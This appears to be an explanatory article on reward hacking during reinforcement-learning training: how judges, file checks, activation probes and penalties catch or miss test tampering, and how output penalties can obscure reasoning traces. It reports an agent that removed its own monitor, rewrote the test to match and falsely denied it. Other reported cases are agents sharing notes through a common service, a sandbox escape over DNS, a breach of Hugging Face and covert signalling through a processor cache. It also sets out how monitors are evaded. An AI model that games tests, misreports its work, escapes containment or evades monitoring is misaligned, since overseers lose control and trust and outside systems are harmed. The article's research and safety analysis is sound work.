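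For a developer deciding whether to use environment checks, the most useful experiment would have one judge score the same transcripts with and without the final state of the files, at the same false-positive rate. *hacktrace* provides only indirect evidence. Its combined detector had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.987 for the best single reading of the activations. Some of that gain may come from the two additional activation readings, and none of it measures a language-model judge reading a transcript. An AUC of 0.987 also leaves little room for improvement. A judge that misses half the violations in a large software project could gain much more from seeing the files, but the *hacktrace* result can't be used to estimate how much.

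The researchers also used the detector's score as a penalty during training. Without the penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. With a strong penalty, that share fell to 1–5%, and the share of all attempts that honestly passed both the visible and hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%. A weak penalty often failed because a detected shortcut could still receive a higher reward than an honest attempt that failed.

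A penalty based on word patterns in the final files failed even at full strength. By step 240, the model was writing shortcuts mostly without comments, the word-pattern detector missed nearly all of them, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. A penalty based on the 22 file features held up over the same period, with 1.2% cheating. A detector that reads the final files is therefore reliable only if the model can't change the features being checked and still cheat. All these training runs used one 8-billion-parameter model for at most 360 steps, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the detector.

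### A replaced test and a false denial

In October 2026, OpenAI reported a case from its own engineering work in which the files contradicted an agent's statement. GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new design that followed a reference version. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the agent removed the program's monitoring component and replaced a test that required the component with one that required its absence. It reported that the work was done but did not mention the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the component, it said no. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the discovery to 6 October.

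The finished program would pass the new test, so a judge that saw only the final answer and the test run would find them consistent. Comparing the finished files with the originals shows that the denial is false, because the component was there before the episode and gone afterwards, and the test now checked for the opposite result. Running the original test on the finished program would also show this. Neither check depends on the reasoning trace or on asking the agent again.

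The comparison doesn't show why Astra made the change or why it denied it. The reference version had no monitoring component, so copying it faithfully would remove the monitor, and an engineer who removes a feature normally updates its test. But another agent had instructed Astra not to disable the monitor. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is considering both harmless excess persistence and a tendency to evade monitoring. These explanations would call for very different responses, even though the changed files would be the same in either case.

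### Legitimate edits and unrecorded state

Many test edits are legitimate. If customers want invoices rounded differently, the tests' expected values have to change along with the code. Sometimes the test itself is wrong. In one ImpossibleBench task, the altered test required two references to a Python class to be different when they should have been the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining the error. Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating because the instructions said not to modify the tests, but the same edit would have been good work if the instructions had been to repair anything broken.

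Failing every episode with a changed test file would penalize honest work on some tasks, but ignoring such changes would reward tampering. The developer can partly avoid this problem by stating in each task which tests the model may edit and keeping the others fixed. For edits to the permitted tests, a judge can read the file comparison alongside the instructions.

For a bug fix, a judge can also check an edited test mechanically by running it on the original and repaired code. The test should fail on the first and pass on the second. The edited invoice test expects 33, 33 and 33, which the original code already returned, so it passes on both and provides no evidence of a repair. This check catches tests that a model has weakened until the old bug satisfies them. It would not have caught Astra's replacement test, which fails on the original program, where the component was present, and passes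 on the changed one. That result makes the replacement look like a proper test of a new requirement, so someone has to compare it with what the user asked for.

A comparison can cover only the state that someone recorded. A developer who saves only the project folder will miss a changed package elsewhere on the machine, and one who saves the whole container will miss a message on another server. A task the model schedules for later may alter files after the developer takes the final copy.

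Mediafax describes a case from OpenAI's training runs in which the missing state was outside the episode. Models in separate runs left messages and notes in Artifactory, an internal service that the episodes shared, and other agents used them to improve their own answers. The files inside such an episode could look normal, and the original tests could pass in a clean copy, because the answer might be correct.

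OpenAI is concerned that this kind of communication undermines the assumption that training examples are independent. Under GRPO, an attempt that benefits from another agent's notes gets credit for that agent's work. The developer has to either detect this by recording what each episode reads from and writes to the shared service, or prevent it by giving each episode its own copy of the service and deleting that copy afterwards.

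## Deciding which evidence may affect the reward

A developer may have a judge that reads reasoning traces, another that reads only actions, and programs that compare files and rerun tests. Any of their verdicts could go into the reward. Doing so would make the model less likely to repeat the behaviour they flag, but it would also reinforce any change in the evidence that avoids a flag. This is a risk because some evidence is much easier to change than the behaviour it reveals.

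### Reading a trace and rewarding it

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the split invoice task and the grader uses the rewards from Wong and colleagues: 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3.0 for passing the tests. A judge with the full view subtracts 3.0 from the reward for every attempt it flags. In eight attempts, the model runs the refresh script. In six of these, the model explains in its reasoning trace that the script will copy the wrong output into the tests, and the judge flags them. The traces for the other two contain only "refresh and rerun", and the judge does not flag them.

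| What the model did | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered and wrote down the plan | 6 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Tampered and wrote "refresh and rerun" | 2 | 3.5 | +1.73 |
| Repaired the function | 2 | 3.5 | +1.73 |
| Tried to repair it and failed | 6 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces silent tampering exactly as strongly as an honest repair. It discourages tampering when the model states its plan to tamper, but the model can avoid the penalty either by not tampering or by not stating the plan. Learning to omit a sentence is a small change compared with learning to fix bugs better.

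If the judge had read the traces without affecting the reward, all eight tampering attempts would have earned 3.5, with an advantage of +0.77 each. Training would still have reinforced the tampering, but would not have favoured the silent attempts over the others. The developer would also have learned from the six written plans which script to remove.

The flag rate falls whether the model stops tampering or only stops writing about it, so the rate alone can't show which happened. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (March 2025) found that penalising reward hacking detected in the chain of thought can fail to suppress the hacking and can lead to obfuscated reasoning.

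### Penalties on the output can change the reasoning

Hiding the trace from every judge that affects the reward is not enough to protect the reasoning from training pressure. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) trained models against penalties that depended only on the final output and found that the penalised content also became rarer in the reasoning. They call this feedback spillover.

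The cause is visible in the update itself. Write $c$ for the reasoning trace, $o$ for the output, $T$ for the task reward and $P$ for the penalty, which is zero or negative. In simplified form, each attempt moves the model's weights in the direction

$$(T + P)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(c) + \nabla \log \pi(o \mid c)\big]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the direction that makes the trace more likely, and the second is the direction that makes the output more likely given that trace. Multiplying out the brackets produces the term $P\,\nabla \log \pi(c)$, so a penalty on the output also lowers the probability of the reasoning that came before it. If traces that mention a loophole tend to lead to answers that mention it, training makes those traces rarer even though no judge has read them. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover. Their remedy, reward targeting, deletes $P\,\nabla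 \log \pi(c)$ from the update.

A second route, parametric spillover, remains after the deletion. The same weights produce the trace and the output, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking text everywhere, including in the trace. The remedy is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the output, an arrangement called "mind and face".

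Drori and colleagues tested both remedies in three environments and averaged ten runs for each result. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer by calling a Python script that checked it. The researchers randomised the answer, so the model could find it reliably only by reading the script. One version of the penalty applied when the output contained the word "verifier", and another used a language model to detect talk of reading the checking code. With either version, the model kept submitting correct answers but mentioned reading the script less often in its reasoning. Using both remedies together eliminated this effect and kept the training reward high.

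The second environment gave Qwen3-4B questions with randomised answers, along with a hint that contained the answer. A judge penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. The model kept taking its answers from the hint but mentioned it much less often in the trace. The remedies were less successful here because each reduced the training reward, and with both in place it was close to zero.

In the third environment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty if the output contained the fully expanded derivative. The model then stopped writing the expanded derivative in its reasoning trace as well. A reader objected that this was not an example of hiding, because a model that doesn't write the expansion anywhere has stopped doing what the penalty was meant to stop. Drori and colleagues agreed and now present the case as evidence that an output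 penalty can greatly change how a model reasons, which is a weaker claim than that the model obfuscated its reasoning.

Both remaining demonstrations of a model concealing something it still did involved simple shortcuts. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) is an earlier account of the checking-script experiment. Commenting on it, Rohin Shah pointed out that the hack probably needed little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task can learn heuristics specific to it. The later environments partly address the second point. On the first, Drori and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the finding that models struggle to hide reasoning they need. Their models omitted steps they didn't have to write down, or claimed to have used one method when they had clearly used another.

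The effect of a penalty also depends on what it targets. In the script and hint tasks, the model was penalised for mentioning the shortcut, but the task reward depended on taking it, so the model could get the full reward only by using the shortcut without mentioning it. A judge that penalised opening the checking script would have made the shortcut itself not worth taking. The results are therefore more worrying for judges that respond to what the model admits in its final message than for judges that respond to what it did.

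### When the two rewards conflict

Rewards on reasoning have damaged monitorability in some experiments and left it intact in others. One explanation divides the total reward into a part that depends only on the reasoning text and a part that depends only on the output. The first part shapes what the model writes in its reasoning, while the second reinforces whatever computation produces a good output. Under this explanation, monitorability is damaged when any truthful description of that computation would score poorly on the first part.

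A penalty for reasoning about test tampering conflicts with a grader that rewards tampering, because the model has to work out how to tamper without writing that reasoning down. A reward for writing only in capital letters is orthogonal to the task, since a model can state its plan to hack the tests in capitals as easily as in lower case. A reward for logically sound steps is aligned with a grader that rewards correct answers, because writing better steps helps the model reach correct answers.

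Researchers tested the prediction on two tasks. In one, a model tracked a coin's state through a series of flips. In the other, a model put a backdoor into code. The monitor looked for reasoning about the coin or the backdoor. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin task, a length penalty was enough to make the model use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence, although nobody had asked it to hide anything.

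Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to optimise. Some earlier experiments may therefore have shown no obfuscation because training ended before the model learned it. The risk would be greater in a long commercial training run, where the model has more time to learn.

On this account, the same penalty can be harmful in one environment and fairly harmless in another. In the invoice task, penalising talk of tampering conflicts with a grader that runs whatever tests the model left behind, because that grader can reward tampering. If the grader runs the original tests in a clean copy, tampering gets no reward, and the trace with the highest reward can describe an honest repair. The developer would do best to fix the grader first. But developers add a judge largely because they don't know which of their environments have loopholes, so they often can't tell before training whether the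 penalty will be harmful.

The account also depends on the model's reasoning being transparent and on the important computation taking place in the trace. Neither is true of an easy hack that the model can carry out without writing out its reasoning. Nor does the output reward act only on the computation, since Drori and colleagues found that penalties on the output changed the words of the trace. A developer can use the account to rule out the worst combinations, but not to show that the others are safe.

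### An output-only judge over ten training runs

In experiments by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning trace, and the judge read only its answer. They trained the model for 400 steps and repeated each experiment ten times with the training problems in a different order. Most runs ended in reward hacking, even with a penalty from the judge, Qwen3 235B.

To find out how the hacks got past the judge, they had a language model list features of the answers and then checked which features were associated with missed hacks. The table lists some of these features and the share of all hacks that had each one. A negative correlation means the judge was less accurate on hacks with that feature.

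| Feature of the hack | Runs without a judge | Runs with the judge | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.033 |
| Test printouts with labels such as "Example 1" | 5% | 21% | −0.031 |
| Printed message "All tests passed!" | 0% | 2% | −0.035 |
| Paragraph at the end doubting the code | 12% | 3% | +0.135 |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken, incomplete or inefficient | 42% | 6% | +0.171 |

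Explanations after the code became more than five times as common. The judge's prompt included instructions not to treat comments and explanations as faithful, and to concentrate on what the response did. But the correlations in the first three rows are tiny, so these explanations can account for only a small part of the judge's failures. Some of the added prose helped the judge, which was more accurate on hacks with an introduction before the code. These introductions rose from 20% to 37% of hacks.

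The feature in the last row has the strongest correlation. Without a judge, the model admitted in 42% of its hacks that something was wrong with the code. With the judge, it did so in 6%, close to the 7% in runs where the loophole didn't exist. This resembles the silent tampering in the invoice example, except that the admissions disappeared from the output. The evidence is correlational, and attempts from the same run aren't independent, so the comparison doesn't prove that the penalty removed the admissions.

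What the model learned also reduced the accuracy of judges that weren't used in training. In the first three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three other judges, accuracy fell by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1). Keeping a second judge out of training is therefore a weaker check than it appears, since both judges may miss the same hacks. With only three runs, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for GLM 5.1 runs from 12% to 48%. Wong and colleagues also suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate.

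Accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well a judge would work during training. On validation data, Qwen3 235B caught 67.3% of hacks with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, and GLM 5.1 caught 67.0% with a rate of 4.2%. Yet the models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems after training, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate. Comments that justified replacing the tests seemed to influence GLM 5.1's verdicts more when it reasoned first.

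### How much a judge has to catch

The incentive to hack depends on the judge's error rates, the size of the penalty and how often honest attempts succeed. In the earlier example of a judge that is right 90% of the time, a hack earned $0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.80$ on average. The figure of 1.25 for an honest attempt comes from a 35% solve rate and a 10% chance that a false alarm costs it 3.0, the standard penalty in the appendix of Wong and colleagues' paper:

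$$0.35 \times 3.5 + 0.65 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25$$

The paper mentions penalties only on correct attempts, which would give about 1.45. The published figure of 1.25 therefore requires the judge to also flag a tenth of the honest failures.

Now hold false positives at 10% and let recall fall. If the judge catches a share $r$ of the hacks, each hack earns $3.5 - 3r$ on average. This equals 1.25 when $r$ is 0.75, so hacking pays once recall falls below 75%. More generally, with solve rate $q$, false-positive rate $f$ and penalty $K$, honest work pays better only if

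$$r > f + \frac{3(1-q)}{K}$$

| Change to the example | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| None: 35% solve rate, penalty of 3.0 | 75% |
| Harder problems, 20% solve rate | 90% |
| Easier problems, 49% solve rate | 61% |
| Penalty doubled to 6.0 | 42.5% |
| Penalty halved to 1.5 | 140%, which is impossible |

With the halved penalty, a hack that the judge catches still earns 2.0, more than the average honest attempt. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that low-weight penalties failed to reduce hacking, and that the model had no need to evade the judge first. The rows for easier and harder problems also fit their results. Hacking began about 70 steps later on average with easy problems than with hard ones, and easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a judge. On a problem the model never solves, the required recall exceeds 100%, so a hack earns more than an honest failure whatever the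 judge does.

By the same formula, the real judge, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, needed a recall of 68.5% to keep hacking from earning more than honest work. Its recall on validation data was 67.3%, so hacking earned slightly more even before the model had learned any evasion. If recall later dropped to 40%, a hack would earn 2.3.

The formula treats the judge's errors as random, and Wong and colleagues tested how much that assumption matters. They built artificial judges by flipping a random share of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. With 30% of the labels flipped, the formula gives 1.40 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so the model should strongly favor hacking. Yet this 70%-accurate judge suppressed hacking as well as or better than the real judges, which had been at least as accurate before training. A judge that makes predictable mistakes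 can be worse than one that makes more mistakes at random.

### Penalties and screening

A larger penalty lowers the recall the judge needs but increases the reward for fooling it. Screening, which drops flagged attempts from training, avoids part of this problem, but it reinforces missed hacks almost as strongly as a penalty does. For example, a group of 16 attempts might contain no correct solutions, one hack that the judge misses and one that it catches. With a penalty of 3.0, the caught hack gets the same reward as an honest failure, 0.5, and the missed hack has an advantage of about +3.9. With screening, the caught hack is dropped and the missed hack has an advantage of about +3.7.

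False alarms make a bigger difference. Suppose all 16 attempts are honest failures and the judge wrongly flags one. A penalty gives that attempt a reward of −2.5 and an advantage of about −3.9, while the other fifteen each get an advantage of about +0.3. The model can learn from this group only to write text that the judge is less likely to flag. With screening, the remaining rewards are all equal, so the group has no effect.

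This may be why screening helped with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the network's internal activity. A model can evade a probe by changing its text, or by changing its internal activity so that the same text gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues measured the second kind of evasion as the difference between the probe's scores on the trained and original models, which they called representation drift. A negative value means that the trained model's activity gets a less suspicious score. Under ordinary penalties the average drift was −0.24. The models first learned hacks that the probe had always missed, and their internal activity shifted only after hacking had become common.

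Screening with probes produced no drift. Models still hacked in those runs, using answers the probe had scored too low from the start. Screening with language-model judges worked no better than a penalty. A judge reads only text, so internal drift can't fool it, and screening still gives full reward to wording that gets past the judge.

Stronger penalties went with less hacking ($r = -0.65$) and, more weakly, with more drift ($r = -0.24$). Wong and colleagues measured strength as the ratio of the average penalty size to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking began, so it mainly captures false alarms. The strongest setting made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight. In 40% of those runs, the model learned to satisfy the probe instead of the tests and ended up giving only incorrect answers.

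A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs prevented every outbreak of hacking when the researchers repeated those runs with the same order of problems. It still suppressed hacking in seven runs with new orders, but the drift reached −0.32. Avoiding this drift would mean doing each training run twice, which is impractical at commercial scale.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other environments. In one, a model answering patients' questions received partial credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested. In the other, the reward for writing short biographies gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them. They lowered the cut-offs so that the monitors caught more, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a screened probe. In the medical task, these changes reduced hacking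 to about the rate in runs without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The improved judge raised the share of stated facts that were correct from 11% without a judge to 32%, still below the 49% from training without the double weight.

All these results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers already knew the loopholes and could label them. A larger model might find subtler ways around a judge, though a stronger judge might also catch more. Because Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning, the experiments can't show how a trace would have changed under the same penalties. They do show that a model can learn to evade a judge even when the judge sees no trace.

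### What developers hide from their graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence a company should assemble before it continues a large reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that under these guidelines automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. It also reports that developers should still tune the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. This amounts to penalising actions and outputs while keeping the trace for monitoring. It avoids direct pressure on the reasoning but does not prevent the spillover that Drori and colleagues found.

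Anthropic has accidentally broken this rule more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects the cases that the company has disclosed. In its risk update for Claude Mythos, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Opus 4.6 documents an earlier error that exposed a much smaller number of traces, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also lists an exposure caused by miscommunication during the training of Opus 4.

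OpenAI found similar errors when it built a system to detect graders that could see reasoning and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small, because seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected.

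Redwood mostly accepted this, saying that the evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The developer would lose evidence about the model's goals, even if the trace still revealed most harmful acts.

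In that scenario, the grader would have penalised 0.1% of 1.5% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. Redwood's review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Redwood uses that figure to argue that the affected training could still exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on the subject. The correct figure weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens if the run contained ten trillion, as Redwood guesses.

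OpenAI's comparison of graders was also too coarse to rule out a small effect. Graders with and without the trace agreed about as often as two graders without it whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood notes that if the two graders without the trace disagreed 3% of the time, a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put direct pressure on the reasoning, and the properties it tested didn't change substantially. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any of the released models. But mentions of misaligned goals may change faster or slower under training than those properties.

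Redwood thinks other causes may have influenced the affected models' reasoning more than this small amount of accidental grading did. These include spillover from output rewards and training new models on text from older ones, which could pass on reasoning that is already hard to monitor. Redwood therefore warns companies and campaigners against focusing too much on whether graders see the trace.

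### Four ways to use the evidence

The most cautious choice is to read the trace without letting it affect the reward. This suits the trace best because the trace can reveal a plan that no other record contains, and training directly against the trace could remove that plan from it. However, hacking still receives full reward until someone repairs the environment. People can manage the repairs when one loophole affects a whole set of tasks, as `run_tests()` did, but they may not be able to keep up with thousands of environments that each have their own faults.

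Screening is most attractive when false alarms are common or when the monitor is a probe. It wastes some episodes, and if the monitor flags many attempts in a group, the rest may vary too little for the model to learn from them. Screening also doesn't make it safe to use a verdict from the reasoning trace. In the invoice example, dropping the six attempts with written plans would leave the two silent hacks with an advantage of +1.22, while the hacks with a stated plan would not be reinforced. Training would still favor silence, though about half as strongly as under the penalty.

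Penalties based on actions can remove the reward advantage of hacking if the judge catches enough of it. They work best when the evidence is something the hack requires. A model can cheat without admitting it, but it can't weaken a test without changing what the test accepts, which a file comparison or a rerun of the original tests can detect. A developer could also remove comments and explanations before the judge sees the code, though this would hide the model's admissions along with its excuses. Wong and colleagues didn't try this. Penalties on actions can still affect the reasoning, so the developer has to keep measuring how informative the traces are.

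Penalizing the reasoning could help most when actions provide the least evidence. In deliberate underperformance, for example, the trace may be the only evidence in a single episode. A penalty may also be reasonable for properties unrelated to misconduct, such as the soundness of a proof, because the text that scores best can also be true. If the penalty targets misconduct, however, the developer would be training on the only record that could show whether it had worked. A clean trace afterwards could come from an honest model or from one that had learned to leave signs of misconduct out of its reasoning.

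## Watching training runs in progress

OpenAI has a language model read the reasoning traces from its most advanced training runs but doesn't use the verdicts in the reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the monitoring system. Diario TI reports that when a monitor flags a training episode, the company neither changes the episode's reward nor drops it from training. A hack therefore keeps its full reward until someone repairs the environment or stops the run. The monitors also run asynchronously, so training continues while they check episodes, and the model may already have learned from an episode by the time an alert reaches a person. The judge's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly people hear of a problem and what they do about it.

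The system covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI expanded it after July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The misalignment monitors weren't running in those evaluations.

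### From probes to people

The system spends little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. The first layer is a set of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this produces many false alarms. Everything the probes flag goes to the next layer. A random 5% of what they don't flag goes there too, because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If a workload contained 40 episodes of a kind that the probes always missed, this sample would include two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none.

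Frontier training runs skip the probes and start with the second layer, a reviewer model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use, but only from a recent stretch of the episode, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. On frontier runs it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent then works from its own summary, which may leave out a step the judge needs to see. Because a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

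The reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted, so it would not see the contents of the refresh script in the split invoice episode. It also reads the kind of justification that may have misled the judge in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation.

Flagged cases go to an investigative agent, which can read the transcript across all the monitored agent's context windows, check the purpose of an evaluation, and write and run code in an isolated environment. The purpose matters because breaking into a server may be the assigned task in a cybersecurity evaluation and a serious violation anywhere else. OpenAI uses a security investigator to look for cases that need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the isolated environment where it works), and an alignment investigator to look for behaviour worth studying.

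On sensitive workloads, the comparison with network logs and other telemetry comes only after these steps, once a model reading the transcript has found something suspicious. If an action leaves no sign in the transcript, these logs can't help catch it unless a separate network alarm goes off.

The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. For other workloads, OpenAI pages staff only during working hours, and it has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. It limits paging because of false alarms. If the reviewer reads a million turns a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the investigators receive 1,000 false cases a day. Even if they dismiss 99% of those, ten a day still reach a person.

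Each extra layer can also dismiss a real case. If the reviewer catches 80% of serious violations and each of two later stages passes on 90% of those it receives, only about 65% reach a person. OpenAI has not published the real rates. It tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and says that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same family. It acknowledges that part of this advantage came from a prompt optimised for Sol. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of the version in use up to 21 July, before the expansion.

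### An escape during training

On 20 September 2026, a model in a frontier training run reached the live internet from an environment that should have had no access to it. Rediff's *OpenAI halts training of top AI models after agent bypasses curbs* quotes OpenAI's incident report at length. The model's task was to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using biographical details and clues from the post. It had a search tool that worked on an offline copy of the web.

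When the tool returned unrelated results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find information. It downloaded the benchmark's questions and evaluation script from the offline copy and searched them for the answer. This was already an attempt at reward hacking, although the agent had not yet left the sandbox.

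After that search proved inconclusive, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot directly, but a proxy blocked the request. The environment's resolver for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, could still reach the public internet. The agent used it to send questions to a chatbot through a public domain service. The first attempts failed, but after raising its script's waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds, the agent received the reply "The capital of France is Paris". It sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task. The other four asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

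According to Doan in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert on Slack within three more minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it was supposed to stop at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

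Roughly nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after a person knew about the alert. A perfect judge would have saved at most about 15 minutes, while a working automatic stop would have saved hours. Even a 15-minute delay may have been too long to prevent the exchange with the chatbot. The agent could have sent its eighteen questions one after another, with a 19-second wait for each, in less than six minutes, although it may have spent longer reasoning between them.

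Neither Rediff nor Doan identifies the evidence that raised the alert. If the September system worked as OpenAI described it in October, the reviewer model probably flagged the episode first, since frontier runs skip the probes. The reviewer would have had the reasoning trace but may not have needed it. The tool calls included a blocked request to a chatbot, followed by DNS lookups used to carry questions. An action-only judge that knew about the internet restriction could have flagged this, and a log of DNS traffic could also have revealed it. An output-only judge would have had much less evidence, because a correct answer looks the same whether it came from the offline web or from a chatbot. The case shows that OpenAI's system can catch a real escape during training, but not how much the reasoning trace contributed.

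In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach it, and monitoring detected this. The company abandoned the model, even though it said the existing reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty can make such behaviour less likely in later episodes, but it can't retract questions the agent has already sent.

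Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October without internet access. Agents that OpenAI used to test this setup still found ways out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also found a way to communicate by manipulating data in a processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. A message sent this way would not appear in a network log or a comparison of files, and the commands might look like a performance test, so a judge might need the reasoning trace to recognise the communication. OpenAI says it has fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

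### Replaying the July attack

The July evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and coordinated through a message board they improvised in the Artifactory service. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model took part, and the unreleased model drove most of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

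OpenAI later fed the recorded activity to its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents before they reached external services.

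The replay is useful as a regression test, a check that a system now handles a failure it once missed. It is weaker evidence about how the system would handle the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this attack and its engineers knew what kind of behaviour the monitors had missed. Even if nobody wrote a prompt with the recording in mind, people choose what to improve partly based on the failures they know about. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

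An attack by many agents also gives a monitor many chances to detect it. Suppose the reviewer catches only 1% of transcripts that contain an escape. If 300 agents escape and the reviewer's errors are independent, it still has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one. An early alert in the replay could therefore come from a reviewer that misses most individual escapes.

The published result also doesn't include a false-positive rate. Ordinary transcripts in a test like ExploitGym are full of attempts to break into systems, so a monitor could detect the July escape quickly by flagging almost everything. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to run the same monitors on ExploitGym episodes in which the agents stayed within bounds.

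A recording also can't test how people respond to an alert. The September delay of two and a half hours would have fitted easily into a margin of 30 hours, which is the strongest point in favour of OpenAI's conclusion. But the July attack began in an evaluation, and OpenAI's October rules allow only alerts from frontier training to page someone at night. Under those rules, an alert from an evaluation at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would close this gap if it worked.

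The September detection avoids several of these weaknesses. OpenAI didn't know about the DNS gap beforehand, the alert came from a system in normal use, and a person had to respond to it. But a live detection doesn't establish recall either, because nobody can count the escapes that went unnoticed.

### Reasoning as evidence after an incident

METR and Redwood Research also investigated the July attack, examining the agents' reasoning and collaboration as well as their behaviour. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. Someone who saw only the actions might conclude the opposite, since The Tribune reports that the agents accessed test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Access logs could look much the same in either case, so judging the motive depends heavily on what the agents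 wrote, in their reasoning or to one another.

The right fix depends on the agents' motive. Moving the answers somewhere safer might remove the temptation if the agents only wanted the answers, but it would leave much of the incentive in place if they were trying to work out how the scorer would judge them. OpenAI likewise attributes the attack to attempts to complete the evaluations, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses, among its lessons, reward hacking and the risk that persistence amplifies misalignment.

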